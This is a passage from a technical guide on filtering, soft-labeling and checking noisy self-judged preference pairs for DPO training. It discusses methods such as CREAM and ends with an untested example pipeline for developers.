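Once the candidates are fixed, the developer can drop pairs with doubtful labels or give them less weight. The simplest filter is to have the model judge each pair in both orders and drop the pair if the winner changes. If each verdict is right with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, the filter keeps a fraction $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ of the pairs, of which $p^2/(p^2+(1-p)^2)$ have the right label. When $p$ is 0.6, it keeps 52% of the pairs and raises accuracy from 60% to 69%. It doesn't remove errors that the model repeats regardless of order.

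*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tested this on 15,000 pairs of arguments with human ratings. A 4-billion-parameter judge gave no consistent winner for 33.5% of pairs and agreed with people on 78.5% of the rest. A 31-billion-parameter judge left 10.7% undecided and was about equally accurate on the rest, so the main benefit of the larger judge was that the filter discarded fewer pairs. In a small trial, *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) used the same filter to keep 307 of 382 pairs written by a 0.6-billion-parameter model. After DPO on 89 of them, the model won 18 of 24 held-out comparisons and lost two.

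A margin threshold drops pairs whose scores are too close. The right threshold depends on the judge's noise. In the running example, requiring a gap of one point between single judgments keeps 26% of random pairs, and 70% of their labels are correct. Requiring a gap of half a point between averages of nine judgments keeps 21% of pairs, and 95% of their labels are correct.

*Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (Diwan, Ergen et al., 2025) filters preference pairs without a judge. It keeps a pair only if the two answers' average log-probabilities per token, under the model before DPO, differ by more than a threshold. Keeping 31% of UltraFeedback raised Llama 3 8B's MT-Bench score from 7.4 to 7.8 out of 10. Mistral 7B did best with 70%, and no single threshold suited every model. The thresholds ranged from 0.5 to 2. Thresholds that high could discard nearly every self-generated pair, because two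 long answers from one model typically differ much less on this measure than the two answers in an UltraFeedback pair.

Soft labels keep the doubtful pairs but reduce their influence. If the chosen answer has a probability $c$ of being better, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w \succ y_l) + (1-c)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l \succ y_w)$$

At the start of training, a soft label of $c$ multiplies the pair's update by $2c-1$. Hard labels that are right with probability $c$ give the same average update, but each step is full-sized, and wrong labels push in the opposite direction from right ones. Soft labels therefore make training steadier without adding information about which answer is better.

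*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) lists asking for a numerical preference as a third way to get $c$ from a judge, besides repeated votes and verdict probabilities. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* explains that cDPO instead uses one estimated error rate for the whole dataset. *PLC-DPO* (2026) adds a category for pairs in which neither answer is better, since correcting their labels would be pointless. None of these estimates helps if the judge is confidently wrong.

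### CREAM

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, designed a form of soft labeling for self-rewarding training. It compares how successive versions of a model rank the same answers, on the theory that rankings of equally good answers will keep changing. Each round has these steps:

1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt at temperature 0.8.
2. It scores each answer by $\log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_t$ is the current model and $\pi_0$ the initial one. The score is high if training has made the answer more likely.
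3. The model from the previous round scores the same answers in the same way. In the first round, the initial model's plain log-probabilities take its place.
4. For each prompt, the method compares the two rankings using Kendall's $\tau$. This is the share of answer pairs that both models rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders.
5. It averages $\tau$ over all prompts and converts the average to a consistency rate, $C = (1+\bar\tau)/2$.
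6. DPO trains on the top and bottom answers for each prompt, with $C$ as the soft label.

The judge's temperature has no effect, because the model never samples a verdict. Wang and colleagues chose this kind of scoring because they worked with models of about 7 billion parameters. When they prompted these models to act as judges, performance fell in the first round.

The average rank agreement $\bar\tau$ equals $2C-1$, so it sets the size of the initial update. Llama 3's average was 0.46 after the first round, so the next round would begin with an update slightly less than half the usual size.

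The table gives average accuracy on five question-answering and math benchmarks. Before preference training, the averages were 80.2% for Llama 3 and 49.4% for Llama 2.

| Method | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding, same scores | 81.0% | 80.7% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Soft labels with a hand-picked rate | 80.9% | 81.3% | 48.2% | 50.0% |
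| CREAM | 81.7% | 83.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Outside reward model plus correct answers | 83.1% | 82.1% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

CREAM kept Llama 2 from collapsing but raised its score by only about one point over two rounds, while better labels raised it by ten. Softening labels, as CREAM does, limits the damage from a poor judge but can't supply information the judge lacks. CREAM's ranking accuracy never exceeded 70%.

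CREAM is meant to learn less from pairs that the two models rank differently, but $C$ is an average over all prompts, so the method softens every label in a round by the same amount. Using each prompt's own $\tau$ would fit that aim better. It's not obvious why CREAM beat the hand-picked rate, which also applies equally to every pair. The team tried only five values for that rate, so part of CREAM's advantage may come from using a better value.

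Successive versions of a model can share a bias, so their rankings can agree and still be wrong. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the previous model's ranking with one from the outside reward model. After one round, Llama 2's average was 1.3 points higher, while Llama 3's was about the same. An earlier version of a model may therefore be an adequate check for a strong model but not for a weak one.

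### What filtering throws away

A filter based on the judge's confidence favors the pairs the judge finds easy. Suppose 600 of 1,000 pairs are easy, with each verdict right 90% of the time, and 400 are hard, with each verdict right 55% of the time. Requiring agreement in both orders keeps about 492 easy pairs and 202 hard ones. Hard pairs fall from 40% of the data to 29%, and only 60% of those that remain are labeled correctly. The model then trains less on the questions it most needs to learn.

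*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that in two common datasets, about half of all pairs have scores less than one point apart. It proposes using DPO on the easy pairs and ordinary supervised training on the hard ones. This makes sense when both answers are good, because the model can learn to imitate one without being trained to treat the other as worse. It would do harm if both answers contained the same mistake.

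*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest difference in implicit reward (the quantity $\beta h(y)$ that DPO adjusts), which is nearly the opposite of a margin threshold. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two rules. A wide gap in the judge's scores suggests that the label is right, while a narrow gap in implicit reward means that the model hasn't learned the preference yet. The most useful pairs have both, such as a right and a wrong calculation that are almost equally likely under the model but can be told apart with a calculator.

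That test needs a judge whose scores are independent of the implicit reward. CREAM's scores come from the same log-probability ratio as that reward, so the two gaps would differ only in scale, and the test could not identify pairs the model had yet to learn.

A developer can run the judge more times on hard pairs before discarding them. But if each vote is independent and right 55% of the time, the majority of even nine votes is right only about 62% of the time.

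### Correcting a biased judge

If repeated verdicts agree with one another but not with people, the judge needs different information or a replacement. The most dependable replacement is a program that checks the answer, such as a set of tests for code. Zhou describes a model that wrote 16 programs for each problem and picked the one it judged best. The share of picks it approved was 59 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests, up from a gap of 20 points when it wrote a single program. Of its picks, 29% passed, barely above the average of 27%. A judge from the same family, 4.7 times as large, still had a gap of 38 points.

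Automated checks work only where a program can verify that an answer is correct, and they produce no preference pair when every candidate passes or every candidate fails. They also can't rank two correct answers, so a pipeline may still need a judge for clarity or style.

Written criteria can help with open-ended questions. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge to list the differences between two answers, pick out the ones that matter, and write criteria for that pair before choosing. Its verdicts were reliable labels for DPO and resistant to the bias toward longer answers. A developer could prompt an untrained self-judge to do the same, but these results come from a judge trained for the task.

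A larger outside judge often helps too. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that increasing the judge's size improved a 4-billion-parameter creative writing model even when the judge was already bigger than the model. But judges that were accurate on a fixed test set weren't always the best to train against, because the model's answers change as it learns. An outside judge can also replace the original bias with its own. Auto-J, for example, seemed to favor longer answers.

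Where no better judge exists, the case for using the same model in both roles is that a mediocre judge can still be useful. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) analyzes the expected gain in quality when a judge picks one of two independent answers. If $|\Delta|$ is the difference in quality and $q$ the probability that the judge prefers the better answer, the gain over picking at random is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q - \tfrac{1}{2})\,|\Delta|\big]$$

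The gain is positive if the answers differ in quality and the judge ranks them better than chance when each pair is weighted by the size of that difference. A judge with high overall accuracy can still produce a negative gain if it is right on many trivial differences but wrong on a few serious ones. The paper uses a frozen copy of the initial model as the judge, so training can't make the judge more lenient, but it can't improve the judge either.

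### A worked configuration

The settings below are an example for a developer who has one chat model and no better judge. Nobody has tested this combination, and the numbers are starting points.

| Step | Setting | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Write candidates | Eight per prompt, with a one-line plan at temperature 1 and the answer at 0.7. Remove the plan before judging. | Answers that differ only in wording |
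| Check answers | Use a program for math and code, and pair a right answer with a wrong one. | Shared blind spots |
| Score the rest | A frozen copy of the model scores each answer four times against written criteria, at temperature 0.7. | Random verdicts and lenient drift |
| Pick a pair | Take the highest and lowest average scores. Skip the pair if one answer is over 1.5 times as long as the other. | Small quality gaps and length bias |
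| Compare again | Compare the two directly, four times in each order. Set the pair aside unless most verdicts in both orders favor the same answer. | Position bias |
| Soften the label | Use the share of the eight direct verdicts that favor the chosen answer, up to a maximum of 0.9. | Overconfident labels |
| Train | DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1, for one pass, starting with the clearest pairs. | Noisy updates early in training |

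Judging one prompt's candidates takes 40 calls, so 5,000 prompts whose answers a program can't check would take 200,000. With the running example's spread and noise, and no bias, about 89% of labels would be correct before the second comparison, and the chosen answer would lead the rejected one by an average of 0.32 points. With only two candidates, each judged once, 60% of labels would be correct and the average lead would be 0.07 points. Any bias would lower the 89% and 0.32-point figures. A pilot that scores the same answers repeatedly would show whether the assumed spread and noise are realistic.

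The developer should also train two comparison models from the same starting weights. The first would use the same pairs with shuffled labels. If it improves as much as the main model, the labels aren't responsible for the gain. The second would use candidates and verdicts sampled at a single temperature, with the same number of answers and judge calls as the main model. Comparing the two would show whether using separate temperatures for generating and judging helps enough to justify the extra work.

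People should label about 200 of the pairs, including some that the pipeline set aside. If they often disagree with the judge's unanimous verdicts, the criteria need to change before the judge compares any more pairs. If people can't choose between the answers either, the developer should revisit the candidate answers.
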